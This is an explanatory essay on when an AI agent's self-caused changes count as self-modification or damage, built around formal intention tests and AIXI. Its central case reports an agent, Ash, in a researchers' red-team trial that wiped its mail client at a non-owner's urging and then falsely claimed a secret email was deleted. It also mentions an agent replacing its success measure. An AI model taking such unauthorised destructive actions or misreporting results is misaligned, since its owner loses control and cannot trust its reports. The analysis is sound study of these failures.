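# Self-damage and self-modification in AI systems, and where the line between them lies

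## What counts as the machine, as a change to it and as damage

In artificial intelligence (AI), self-modification usually means that a system changes its own program, its instructions or some other part that governs how it acts. Self-damage means that a system leaves itself less able to do its job. Both can occur in AI agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Today an agent is often a language model that can run commands on a computer. If it can change any file there, it can also change the files it needs to work.

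Suppose a robot drops a weight on the computer that controls it. The computer keeps running, but the robot pulls to the left from then on. A second robot rewrites the part of its own program that steers, and from then on it turns more sharply. Most people would say that the second robot modified itself and the first had an accident. It is harder to say why, because both robots caused lasting changes in their own behaviour. How well the robot works afterwards doesn't settle the question either, since a botched rewrite can leave a robot worse off than a falling weight can.

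"Self-caused change" is a neutral term for any lasting change to a system that its own action or process brought about, whatever the purpose. Whether such a change is also self-modification depends on which parts belong to the system and how strictly one defines "self-modification". Calling it damage requires a standard for how the system should work.

### The parts that an agent's own actions can reach

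*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, describes an agent at any moment as four collections, A = (Θ, M, T, W): the model's parameters, its memory and context, its tools and skills, and the workflow that determines which step or which other agent comes next. An update to any of the four produces the agent of the next moment. This list leaves out hardware, which matters a good deal for a robot, and an owner will want a more detailed one.

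The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a neural network responds. They shape everything an agent does, but most agents cannot change them. Chen and colleagues note that a language model's weights typically stay fixed after deployment. In addition, an agent on someone's laptop often calls a model on a company's servers, so commands run on the laptop cannot reach the weights.

The harness is the ordinary program code around the model. It passes text to the model and carries out the commands the model returns. An agent with enough access can edit or stop this code. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) ranks changes by how far they reach into the implementation, with assets such as tools, skills and memory nearest the surface, followed by the architecture that controls execution, and then the model. A change's depth is probably a poor guide to its effect, since one new line of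 instructions may alter an agent's conduct more than a rewrite of the code that schedules its tasks.

Instruction files hold text that the harness gives the model, and many current agents can easily access them. OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging apps, tools and a store of memories, keeps these files as plain text in a folder. A file of operating instructions and a file on persona and boundaries load at the start of every session, according to the documentation page *Agent workspace*. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break agents of this kind. The agents had an unrestricted command line and could edit any file in the folder, including their own operating instructions.

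Reports differ on how well agents use this access. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by a Northeastern University group that ran several of the same agents, describes agents that set up their own mail, repaired a broken browser and documented how they did it. The page is written to win readers over. Shapira and colleagues found that reliable self-configuration was the exception and that people often had to step in.

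Stored memory affects later behaviour only if something reads it. OpenClaw's file of long-term memories, for instance, should load only in the owner's private session and not in group chats, so the same stored sentence can influence the agent in one conversation but not in the next. Chen and colleagues note more generally that a stored object can have no influence until a later search retrieves it.

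An agent that uninstalls a tool, such as its calendar program, loses an ability, but nobody will notice until a task calls for it. Notes about tools are separate from the tools themselves. In OpenClaw, they are only guidance and don't affect which tools the agent has. Hardware includes the processor and disk and, in a robot, the sensors and motors. A bent wheel changes how a robot moves afterwards. A robot that scratches its casing against a wall has also changed itself, but it will act exactly as before.

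As a rough test, something counts as a change to the machine if it would make the agent act differently on the same request tomorrow. Changes to the weights, the harness and any instruction file that loads every session almost always meet this test, while changes to memory, tools and hardware meet it only in some situations.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes self-evolving agents from static ones by the internal states an agent can modify by itself, rather than by the components it contains. An agent may also be able to alter more than its owner expects. For example, OpenClaw keeps configuration and credentials outside the folder where the agent works by default. But unless the owner turns on sandboxing (a setting that confines the agent's tools), a command with a full file path can still reach the rest of the machine.

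### Where the system ends

When an agent deletes a file of notes, it is unclear whether it has changed itself or only a file. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that questions of this kind have no answer until someone picks a boundary for the agent. It borrows an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick can count as part of the person who acts and perceives, or as one more object, depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program built on a neural network can include the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, and quantities such as the agent's best course of action change with the choice. The paper makes a philosophical argument and leaves a formal proof to later work. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) had already asked which parts of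 a simple program's code are the agent and which are its environment, and found no clear answer where the program is one long run of statements.

Whether a present-day agent counts as modifying itself depends almost entirely on what we include in the system. If the system is only the weights, hardly any deployed agent modifies itself, since all its edits are made outside the weights. If the system is the entire computer, every saved document is a self-modification and the term is no longer useful. Chen and colleagues avoid both extremes by classifying things by what they do. They place files, messages and web pages in the environment and memory entries in the agent, and they count something as part of the agent's state if it stays available and can affect later decisions. A text file can therefore start outside the agent and later become part of it.

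The choice of boundary seems less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues say when the person choosing has a purpose in mind. An owner who has to answer for an agent's conduct has good reason to include the weights, the harness, the standing instructions, the memory that later sessions read, the tools and the hardware within the boundary, because those are the places to look when the agent behaves oddly. But the owner can't move the boundary after an incident to get a more comfortable answer.

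It is also hard to decide what counts as the machine's own action. Abel and colleagues point out that a perverse description could treat a wall struck by a wrecking ball as taking the action of falling over. If someone bumps a robot's arm and the weight it is holding falls, few people would say the robot did the damage itself.

### A wide and a narrow sense of self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives "self-modification" its widest meaning. An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from everything it has done and observed so far. The usual theory treats the policy as fixed, but in this paper each action has two parts, a(t) = (ǎ(t), π(t+1)), where ǎ(t) is what the agent does to the world and π(t+1) is the policy it will follow at the next step. The agent leaves itself unmodified when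 π(t+1) = π(t). The paper's examples include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Both count because both end in a changed policy, though the paper puts "self-modifications" in quotation marks at that point. It also describes a second kind, in which an agent changes its goals and its behavior changes as a result.

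Self-modification in the wide sense is any change, intended or not, that a system causes to the parts of itself that determine its later behavior, so the dropped weight counts.

Less obviously, Everitt and colleagues do not count ordinary learning as self-modification. A standard learning program revises its estimates after each reward, so its moves change over time, but one fixed rule applied to a growing history produces all of them. Taken strictly, this would also exclude much of what Chen and colleagues study, since one could treat a note in an agent's memory as more history for the same rule. The exclusion suits a mathematical model, which can include the whole history at once. But an owner sees an agent behave differently on Tuesday because of a note from Monday, and that is self-modification in the wide sense.

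The narrow sense, also called deliberate self-modification, covers only those self-caused changes that a system makes because of their effect on itself. It includes the robot that rewrote its steering in order to steer differently, but not the robot with the dented computer. A foreseen side effect, which the system predicted but did not act to bring about, falls between these cases. For example, a robot may enter a burning room to close a valve, having predicted that the heat will ruin one of its sensors. The loss is not an accident, but the robot has modified itself only in the wide sense. An outside observer needs tests of intention to tell such cases apart, though a formal model of an agent inside its own world can state the difference exactly.

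### Damage is a verdict against a standard

A wheel's shape is a physical fact, but a bend in it counts as damage only if the wheel was supposed to be round. Philosophers of technology discuss this under the heading of malfunction, and *On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2015) distinguishes two forms of it. An item dysfunctions when it does what it is for less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of its type, as when a starter motor with missing teeth usually starts the car but sometimes does not. An item misfunctions when it has an unwanted effect that could be avoided, as when a camera takes good pictures but grows hot enough to burn its user. Exhaust fumes from a petrol engine are not a misfunction because they are unavoidable, while a horrible squeal is one because cars don't have to squeal.

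The standard for malfunction comes from a machine's specification and design. A telephone that works badly as a doorstop is not malfunctioning, because it was not designed for that use. Floridi and colleagues also note that the function a designer intends can differ from the purpose a user has in mind, and they trace disputes about malfunction to that difference.

They argue that a copy of a program cannot dysfunction. Suppose a programmer meant to write code that multiplies two numbers but wrote code that adds them. Every copy adds equally reliably, so no copy is defective and the fault lies in the design. If a scratched disc corrupts one copy, the fault lies in the disc. Nor can a single copy misfunction, that is, do its work with an unwanted effect, because there are no normal copies to compare it with. A whole type of program can misfunction, but only in a loose sense, when a comparable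 program does the same work without the unwanted effect. One of their examples comes close to self-damage. An update to the online game EVE Online used a file name that the operating system needed for its own start-up file, and several thousand computers then failed to start. On their analysis, the programmers made a mistake, but no copy of the game malfunctioned. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013), an earlier paper by two of the same authors, had already treated malfunction as only one type of computing error.

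de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the conclusion. It presupposes, they argue, that an engineer has complete control over a machine's behaviour through a self-contained piece of software. Modern software is too complex for anyone to find every fault, and many other parties have a hand in making and running it, so performance can vary for the worse with no hardware failure and no design error. In a summary of the paper, de Haas and Houkes add that what failed, and why, generally has no single clear answer.

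The argument by Floridi and colleagues requires copies to stay alike, so agents that edit themselves strengthen the case against it. Two OpenClaw agents that start from the same files will differ within days. If one deletes a needed rule from its instructions, it will work less reliably than the other on the same hardware, which fits the definition of a dysfunction. A defender could reply that instruction files are text, while Floridi and colleagues define software as machine-executable instructions. The disagreement would then be about whether the files are part of the system.

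Damage is relative to a standard, so the same change can be damage by one standard and an improvement by another. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent whose task is to win chess games through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it replace its measure of success with one that always returns the top score. The agent is now perfect by the new measure but ruined as a chess player by the designer's. Similarly, an assistant that removes the instruction to ask before sending mail sends more mail per hour, but its owner loses a check they wanted. The standards of the people in charge can also conflict, since both the company that supplies the model and the owner who writes the instruction files shape how an agent behaves, as Shapira and colleagues describe. When nobody names another standard, the owner's is the sensible default.

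### Two separate questions, and six to ask of any case

A change can be both a modification and damage, so asking which of the two it was is a badly formed question. Modification concerns what changed and what caused the change, while damage concerns whether the result is worse. All four combinations of deliberate or accidental with harmful or harmless occur in ordinary use.

| | Harmful by the owner's standard | Harmless or useful |
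|---|---|---|
| Deliberate (the system acts for the sake of the effect on itself) | An assistant deletes the instruction to ask before it sends mail, so that it can send faster | An assistant adds a line to its instructions so that it will write to its owner in French |
| Accidental (the system neither seeks nor foresees the effect on itself) | An assistant clears old files to free disk space and deletes its own notes among them | An assistant installs a converter for one document, and later sessions find it and use it |

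The rows describe only the change, so the harm must be described separately. An agent may deliberately add rules to its instruction file and accidentally lose some in the process. OpenClaw by default truncates such a file when it exceeds 20,000 characters, so a long enough addition could push part of the text out of the model's view.

Six questions pull these matters apart, and any case of self-caused change can be put through them.

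1. Did the system's own action cause the change? When browser libraries vanished from Bau Lab's agents after a restart of their machine, the restart caused the loss. The agents caused the repair.
2. Did the change reach what fixes later behaviour? If so, and if the system's own action caused it, the system modified itself in the wide sense.
3. Did the system represent that effect beforehand? To do so it needs a self-model, an internal representation of its own parts, state or abilities, and a self-model can be wrong.
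4. Did it act for the sake of that effect? Only then did it modify itself in the narrow sense.
5. Can it detect, remember and reverse the change? If a required file goes missing, OpenClaw puts a marker in its place that the model can read. If the long-term memory file goes missing, OpenClaw leaves it out without a marker. The set-up command can recreate missing default files, but the agent's own additions come back only if someone kept a backup.
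6. Was the change authorised, that is, did whoever has the right to decide how the system is configured permit it? Chen and colleagues insist that evidence of an update's usefulness is not permission to reuse it more broadly. In the trial by Shapira and colleagues the right to change an agent's permissions lay with its owner, and a displayed name was no proof that a message came from the owner.

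## An agent that wiped its own mail client, and how to tell whether it meant to

Ash was one of the six agents in the trial by Shapira and colleagues. Its owner was a researcher named Chris, and it ran on Kimi K2.5, a language model whose weights anyone can download. It had an email address at Proton Mail, a commercial mail service, which had taken a long time to get working. Ash could not register an account through a browser by itself, and after the researchers registered one, it still could not log in because its browser tool was incompatible with Proton's pages. With help from a second AI assistant, the team got mail running through command-line tools, including a program called Eppie. Ash's access to mail depended on how these tools were set up on its own machine, but the mailbox was on Proton's servers.

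### What Ash did

On 2 February 2026, Natalie, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash, asked whether it would keep a secret, a made-up password in an email. Ash agreed, within limits, but then announced on Discord, the chat service where the researchers and agents talked, that it would reply silently by email. Anyone in the channel could see that there was a secret, though not what it was.

Natalie asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting mail, so it offered partial remedies, but she kept pressing. At 5:41 that afternoon, it reported that Eppie had no delete command and listed four options. Ash could reset the entire account, which it said "would delete ALL emails, not just one"; it could treat the email as if it did not exist; it could try the browser again; or Natalie could delete the message from her own sent folder, which Ash called probably the cleanest solution.

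Of the four options, only the browser could have removed the message from Proton's servers. A reset would clear only Ash's machine, and deleting a sent email normally leaves the recipient's copy in place. So the list was already wrong about where the email was stored.

A minute later Natalie asked for the reset. Ash kept looking for other tools instead, then proposed the reset again, this time as a "nuclear" option. She approved, Ash asked her to confirm, and she approved again. Ash then reset the account and reported that it had done so. Some days may have passed between the request and the reset, since Natalie's request is dated 2 February, while Shapira and colleagues label the session log of the reset 7 February on their website.

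The reset removed Ash's local mail set-up, so Ash could no longer access mail. Ash claimed that the secret was gone, but Chris found the email still in the mailbox on Proton's website. "You broke my toy," he wrote, and he reinstalled the mail software by hand. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* points out that a false report like this does further harm because people and agents base their next decisions on it.

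Natalie gave both approvals, but only Chris had the authority to permit a reset. OpenClaw's security guidance advises against giving untrusted people a direct channel to an agent, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up did not follow it.

Shapira and colleagues also say they make no claims about Ash's inner states. When they write that an agent "decided" or "believed" something, they mean only its observable behaviour and what it reported about itself. They do not quite keep to this. In their discussion of the case, they write that Ash failed to realise its owner would also lose the use of the mail, and that it acted destructively when convinced it was morally justified. On their project website, they credit Ash with the right values and catastrophic judgment. These descriptions may be correct, but checking them requires a criterion for intention.

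### One event under several descriptions

The usual starting point is the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which argues that an action can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Suppose a man knows he is sawing a plank but has no idea that it belongs to Smith. He is sawing a plank intentionally and sawing Smith's plank unintentionally, although these are the same action. Anscombe tied this distinction to how he would answer the question "Why?" He can give a reason for sawing a plank, but if someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank, he will reply that he didn't know he was.

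Several descriptions of what Ash did are true. It ran a command, wiped the mail set-up on its machine, cut itself off from its mail, and destroyed something Chris and his colleagues had spent a long time installing. The email survived, so "it deleted the email" is false. Deleting it can only have been Ash's aim, or what Anscombe calls the intention with which it acted. We therefore have to choose a description before we can say whether Ash "did it on purpose".

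The wording affects how serious the event sounds. In the original paper, Shapira and colleagues write that Ash blew up its own mail server. Their website uses "mail application" instead, which is more accurate because Proton's server was never affected.

Donald Davidson added in his essay "Agency" (1971) that an unintended result can still be something the agent did. Someone who empties a cup of coffee, believing it holds tea, spills the coffee unintentionally. Spilling the coffee is still their action because they emptied the cup intentionally. If somebody else jogs their arm, the spill is not their action at all. By this standard, if Ash ran the reset intentionally, the loss of mail access was Ash's doing even if nothing in Ash had predicted it. This settles whether the system's own action caused the change, but not whether it acted in order to lose access.

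Another of Davidson's examples shows that someone can want a result and cause it without doing so intentionally. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) retells it. A climber holds a rope with a companion hanging from it and realises he could save himself by letting go. The thought upsets him so much that his grip fails. His wish to be free of the weight helped to cause the fall, but he did not let go intentionally. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's explanation is that he had no alternative at the moment his hand opened. Ash's case would be similar if merely planning a reset had crashed the mail program, but Ash had alternatives, listed them and asked for confirmation.

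"Unintended" also covers more than one kind of failure. J. L. Austin's "A Plea for Excuses" (1956) distinguishes mistakes from accidents. If I mean to shoot my donkey but take yours for mine and shoot it, that is a mistake. If I aim at mine but the animals move as I fire and I hit yours, that is an accident. Ash's failure to delete the secret was a mistake in this sense, because the reset worked normally but Ash was wrong about what it would affect. If Ash did not foresee losing its mail, that was probably also a mistake, this time about its own workings, since nothing misfired. Calling damage accidental because the agent neither sought nor foresaw it obscures this distinction, which matters because the remedies differ. More reliable execution prevents accidents, but an agent that makes mistakes about itself needs a better self-model.

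A foreseen side effect differs from both an accident and a mistake. The standard illustration is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. The bystander knows that person will die, but the death does not help save the five, who would also be saved if the side track were empty. In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one before it reaches the five, and only the collision with the man on it stops the trolley, so hitting him is the means of saving them. People typically judge diverting the trolley less permissible in the loop case, and the doctrine of double effect also treats the two cases differently. As Halpern summarises it, an action with bad effects is permissible if the agent intends the good effects and does not intend the bad ones as an end or a means, and if the good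 outweighs the bad.

Ash's plan seems to have depended on wiping the messages stored on its machine. Losing access to its mail looks like a side effect, because a reset that somehow left the connection intact would have served the plan just as well.

### A formal test

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this way of thinking into a definition. In its simplest form, an agent that takes action *a* intends outcome *o* if another action *a′* would have been just as good for it, had *a′* also been certain to produce *o*. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would no longer want the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. But he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy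 the car.

The simple definition fails when an agent has several reasons. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep her money if she could have only one of these benefits. All three are her reasons, but no single benefit makes keeping the money as good as giving it. The definition must therefore allow sets of outcomes and keep those sets as small as possible. Otherwise the charity's newsletter, which she receives as a by-product, would also count as intended.

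The definition must also account for chance. Suppose a spy sends false signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by luck, the spy did not intentionally cause that. The definition therefore refers to particular settings, where a setting is one way all the chance factors might turn out.

Ward and colleagues state the full version for a structural causal influence model. This is a diagram of causes and effects in which some variables are the agent's decisions and others its utility, a number for how good things are from its point of view. The model represents the world as the agent believes it to be. An agent that follows a policy, or decision rule, π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

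1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O. Each variable in Y has its own set of settings, and e belongs to that set for every variable in O.
2. For some alternative policy π̂, taken from a reference set of policies the agent could have followed, E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂ with Y fixed]. Here E[U] is expected total utility. "Fixed" means that in its chosen settings each variable in Y takes the value that π would have given it.
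3. No proper subset of Y, and no proper subset of any of the sets of settings, satisfies the second condition.

The second condition matters most. It compares the policy the agent chose with an alternative, supposing that the alternative would have produced the same results. If the agent then has no reason to prefer the policy it chose, those results were its reason for choosing it.

### Would Ash have reset the client if the email had already been gone?

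The following numbers are invented. Suppose Ash can either reset or do nothing. In its model of the world, a reset wipes the mail on its machine. As a result, the email is gone (in reality it was not), Natalie is satisfied, and Ash loses access to its mail. Losing access subtracts 4 points, and the effort of running the reset subtracts 1. Nothing depends on chance, so the settings can be ignored. The table compares three versions of Ash that differ only in what they value.

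| | Values only the email being gone | Values only Natalie's satisfaction | Values both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points if the email is gone | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Points if Natalie is satisfied | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| **Total for resetting** | **5** | **5** | **7** |
| Total for doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing, but the email is gone anyway | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Nothing, but Natalie is satisfied anyway | 0 | 10 | 6 |
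| Nothing, but both are true anyway | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Nothing, but the local mail is wiped anyway | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Nothing, but access is lost anyway | −4 | −4 | −4 |

All three versions reset the client, so an observer would see the same thing each time. Suppose the email had already vanished without Natalie's knowledge, and she was still asking for a reset. The first version would do nothing, because doing nothing now scores 10 and a reset still scores 5. This shows that it originally reset the client in order to delete the email. The second version would reset the client anyway, because a reset scores 5 and doing nothing scores 0, so it never intended the deletion.

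The third version would also reset, by 7 points to 6, but the deletion still played a part in the choice. Fixing both outcomes raises the total for doing nothing to 12, while fixing either one alone leaves it at 6, short of 7. Both outcomes therefore belong to the smallest set that satisfies the definition, so Ash intended both. If an agent would have done the same thing without one of the outcomes, this shows only that the outcome was not enough to decide the choice by itself.

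Wiping the local mail passes the test in every column. If the wipe were going to happen anyway, Ash could skip the effort and get the same benefits, so the definition counts the wipe as intended, as a means. Losing access fails in every column. In the first column, the email being gone together with lost access would score 10 − 4 = 6, more than 5, so the pair satisfies the second condition. Only the third condition, which requires the smallest set, excludes the pair.

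So in this example, Ash intentionally wiped its local mail to achieve something else, but did not intentionally cut itself off. This result depends on treating the wipe and the loss of access as separate variables. Suppose an analyst instead draws a cruder diagram with a single variable, "mail client disabled", that removes the email, satisfies Natalie and subtracts 4 points. If that variable is held fixed, Ash scores 6 by doing nothing and 5 by resetting. Ash now counts as having intentionally disabled its mail client, even though the facts and payoffs are the same.

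Halpern reports the same sensitivity in the loop version of the trolley problem. The bystander intends the collision but not the death if the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, but intends the death if one variable stands for both. Halpern thinks the single-variable model suits a person who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. A sensible model of Ash would likewise use the variables that Ash itself tells apart. This is also Anscombe's point in another form, since choosing the variables amounts to choosing the descriptions.

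The test does not distinguish an accident from a foreseen side effect. If Ash had no idea that a reset would delete its mail, the 4 points would disappear from its model and a reset would score 9 in the first column, but the loss would still count as unintended. To tell the two apart, we have to find out what the agent predicted. That prediction matters in law, where lawyers speak of indirect intent when a side effect of an intended outcome is almost certain. Ward and colleagues note this concept but deliberately leave it out of their own definition.

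### How Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition differs

For Halpern, an agent intended an action if it had at least two options and the one it took had an expected utility at least as high as every other. It intended to affect a variable if, with that variable (or a smallest set that includes it) fixed at the value the action would produce, some alternative in the reference set does at least as well as the action. This condition is much like Ward's. The two accounts largely agree up to this point, and Ward and colleagues built theirs on Halpern's.

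Accounts of intention differ on which outcome the agent intended. For Halpern, an agent intends a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, thinks the value possible, and expects no other possible value to be better. This definition correctly implies that a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation intended to affect whether the patient lived, and intended the patient to live.

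Ward and colleagues object to Halpern's definition with the example of a recommendation algorithm that picks videos to maximise viewing time. Sometimes a viewer falls asleep with the app running. This is the best outcome for the algorithm, but no choice of video makes it more likely. Under Halpern's definition, the algorithm intends only this lucky result, even though it picked the videos to get ordinary viewing. Under Ward's definition, it intends the ordinary viewing and not the lucky result. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision must be an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

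Halpern's and Ward's definitions agree about Ash if the email is either there or gone, but they differ when the outcome has degrees. Suppose Ash thought Natalie might also delete her sent copy, regardless of what Ash did, and it preferred erasing both copies to erasing only its own. By Halpern's definition, Ash would intend only that both copies be erased, even though it couldn't control whether Natalie deleted hers. By Ward's, in the case where Natalie kept her copy, Ash would intend to erase only its own. I find Ward's verdict more natural, and Halpern concedes part of the point by suggesting that "hopes" often fits better than "intends" when the result is a matter of chance.

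Both definitions also need a reference set of alternative actions, and the choice of alternatives can change the answer. In one of Halpern's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both the pay and the impression if the alternative is having no job, but only the impression if the alternative is a job with the same pay that would please his parents instead. For Ash, the natural comparison is between the reset and doing nothing. An analyst could instead compare the reset with another try at the browser. That would also have removed the email if it had worked, so the wish to delete the email would not by itself explain why Ash preferred the reset.

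### What the logs can settle

The team published Discord conversations and session transcripts, so outsiders can check what Ash wrote and ran. In these records, Ash wrote in advance that a reset would delete every email, but the list of four options did not mention that it would also remove Ash's access. There is therefore good evidence that Ash foresaw losing its stored mail, but much weaker evidence that it foresaw being cut off. Shapira and colleagues read the case as a failure to understand consequences.

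The order of events is also evidence about which column of the table fits best. Ash asked before resetting the account, although an agent that valued only the deletion could have reset it as soon as it found the option. Ash also waited after Natalie first requested a reset, which an agent that valued only her satisfaction had no reason to do. This suggests that both considerations mattered, but the evidence is weak because asking for confirmation before a drastic step may simply be a habit the model acquired in training.

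The day after the incident, Chris asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Ash's post included the line "Nuclear options work". An explanation that an agent writes on request after the event is poor evidence of why it acted, and Ash had just misreported whether the email was gone.

The logs cannot contain the run in which the email had already disappeared. Ward and colleagues address this with a second definition, which relies on behaviour alone and doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. They treat the agent as a policy oracle, a function that takes a situation and returns a policy. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if fixing that outcome, or a smallest set of outcomes that includes it, makes the agent change its policy. They prove that the two definitions coincide when the agent makes the best choice under every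 intervention and departs from its fallback policy only for a strict gain.

A test on a simple video game shows why the extra run is necessary. In CoinRun, an agent must reach a coin that normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. Agents trained only on such levels ran right and collected the coin, as if they were after it. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of one of these agents, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course, a difference that ordinary play would not have revealed.

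Ward and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user said "banana" unprompted, but continued when the user said "apple" instead. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

Someone could do the same with Ash by restoring its files and conversation to the moment before the reset, removing the email everywhere, letting Ash find that it was gone, and replaying Natalie's requests. The model, Kimi K2.5, is still available because its weights are public. A language model can answer the same input differently each time, so the experiment would need many runs with the email removed and a matching set with it still there. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures occur, for which one case is enough,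 and did not try to measure how often.

Even a careful rerun could mislead, because telling a model that an outcome is already guaranteed might also affect its behaviour in other ways. In another of Ward's tests, GPT-4 translated a set of French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, since it changed course once the user claimed to know. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the teaching was unintentional. Alternatively, it may have recognised this from the start, and the new wording shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Similarly, telling Ash that the email was already gone might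 remind Ash that the email contained a password.

Intention is difficult to judge because it depends on what the agent believes. Both papers discuss an old example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know they were the same man. Ash called what it reset "the entire account". If it thought this was something on Proton's servers, it did not know that it was changing part of itself, and the wipe was not self-modification in the narrow sense, even if it ran the command deliberately. If it understood that the account was its own mail set-up, it deliberately changed itself as a means to an end. Its wording fits the first reading slightly better, though people also use the word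 "account" loosely.

### Whether a machine can intend anything

Some people would reject the question of intent. They would argue that a language model produces text resembling what people write, and people write about wanting and deciding. Ash's talk of options and confirmation would then echo human conversation, with no more purpose behind it than a recording has. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" too freely for such systems. Ward and colleagues cite work that defines lying by language models without mentioning intent, on the grounds that nobody has clearly defined intent for these models.

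The tests above concern what Ash would do if certain outcomes were already guaranteed, so they do not depend on what, if anything, it is like to be Ash. If Ash resets the client whenever the email is there and leaves it alone whenever the email is gone, the deletion explains the reset in a way that the loss of access does not. That is a claim about behaviour, and it can turn out to be false. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a related view, that it is legitimate to attribute beliefs and goals to a system when doing so predicts what it will do. Shapira and colleagues cite him to justify their choice of words.

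I think the reply succeeds within limits. An owner can use the answer to a counterfactual question to judge whether an agent will disable its own mail again, whether or not machines have experiences. But the reply does not show that Ash intended things as people do. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that any system that adapts under intervention may count as having intent under their behavioural definition. A thermostat would seem to qualify, since it leaves the heating off when the room is already warm. They say that ascribing intent becomes more appropriate the better one can model the system as a rational agent. They call GPT-4 arguably close to such an agent, but they admit that it is unclear how far language models in general can be modelled this way. An agent whose choices change with the phrasing of a request may pass the test under one wording and fail it under another.

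It is also unclear which part of an agent has the intention. GPT-4 aimed at "banana" because of its instructions, and the same weights would have aimed at something else with different ones. Ash's conduct likewise depended on its instruction files, its memory and the conversation with Natalie. Any intention therefore belongs to the model and these inputs together, and an owner who edits one of the files may change that intention.

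The reply also doesn't settle who is to blame. Halpern defines blameworthiness separately from intention, by how much the action raised the probability of a bad outcome, with an allowance for how burdensome the alternatives were. The definition can also use the probabilities the agent ought to have had instead of the ones it had. A doctor who never read a drug's warnings and sincerely thinks it safe is still to blame when a patient dies of a listed side effect. By analogy, if Ash ought to have known what a reset does, it would not be excused because it failed to foresee the loss of its mail. Whether "ought to have known" can apply to a program is a separate question, and Shapira and colleagues reserve the word "responsibility" for people and institutions.

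## Model agents that harm themselves by accident or by choice

It is unclear from Ash's logs whether the agent knew that a reset would affect its own mail set-up. A mathematical model avoids this uncertainty because whoever writes it specifies what the agent believes and wants. In some models the agent damages itself because it doesn't include itself in its picture of the world, while in others it understands the damage and accepts it for a reward.

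Most of these models come from reinforcement learning, where an agent repeatedly acts, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time.

### AIXI and the anvil

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as an ideal agent of this kind. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest description, so simple worlds count for more than complicated ones. Programs that predict AIXI's experience well gain weight. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step. No computer can do the full calculation, but programs can approximate it.

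None of these programs includes AIXI itself. The theory is dualistic, meaning it treats the agent and the world as separate things that only exchange actions and percepts (observations with their rewards). This causes trouble if someone builds an approximation of AIXI on a real computer, in a room with a robot arm, a camera and an anvil, because the agent may drop the anvil on its own hardware.

1. The agent can see the computer and learn facts about it, for instance that anvils flatten boxes of that kind.
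2. It has no way to represent that this box computes its choices. Its hypotheses concern what comes back after an action, and they don't cover where the action comes from. An exact hypothesis is out of reach in any case, because every hypothesis is a computable program and AIXI is not computable.
3. To evaluate dropping the anvil, the agent predicts a picture of a flattened box and then adds up the rewards from the best choices it would make afterwards. In this calculation, it goes on choosing as well as ever.
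4. If dropping the anvil earns even a small reward, perhaps for clearing a shelf, the agent drops it.
5. The anvil destroys the agent, which therefore never receives the evidence that would correct the mistake.

A defender of AIXI can reply that the agent might learn caution from minor damage. Suppose a dent in the computer makes the arm swing left whenever the agent selects "straight". Some program in AIXI's collection will predict that poor control follows a dent, and the agent will start to avoid dents. It will wrongly attribute the problem to a change in the arm rather than in its own reasoning, but it will still avoid the anvil. This defence requires a series of survivable accidents that resemble the fatal one and happen before it, which nobody can guarantee.

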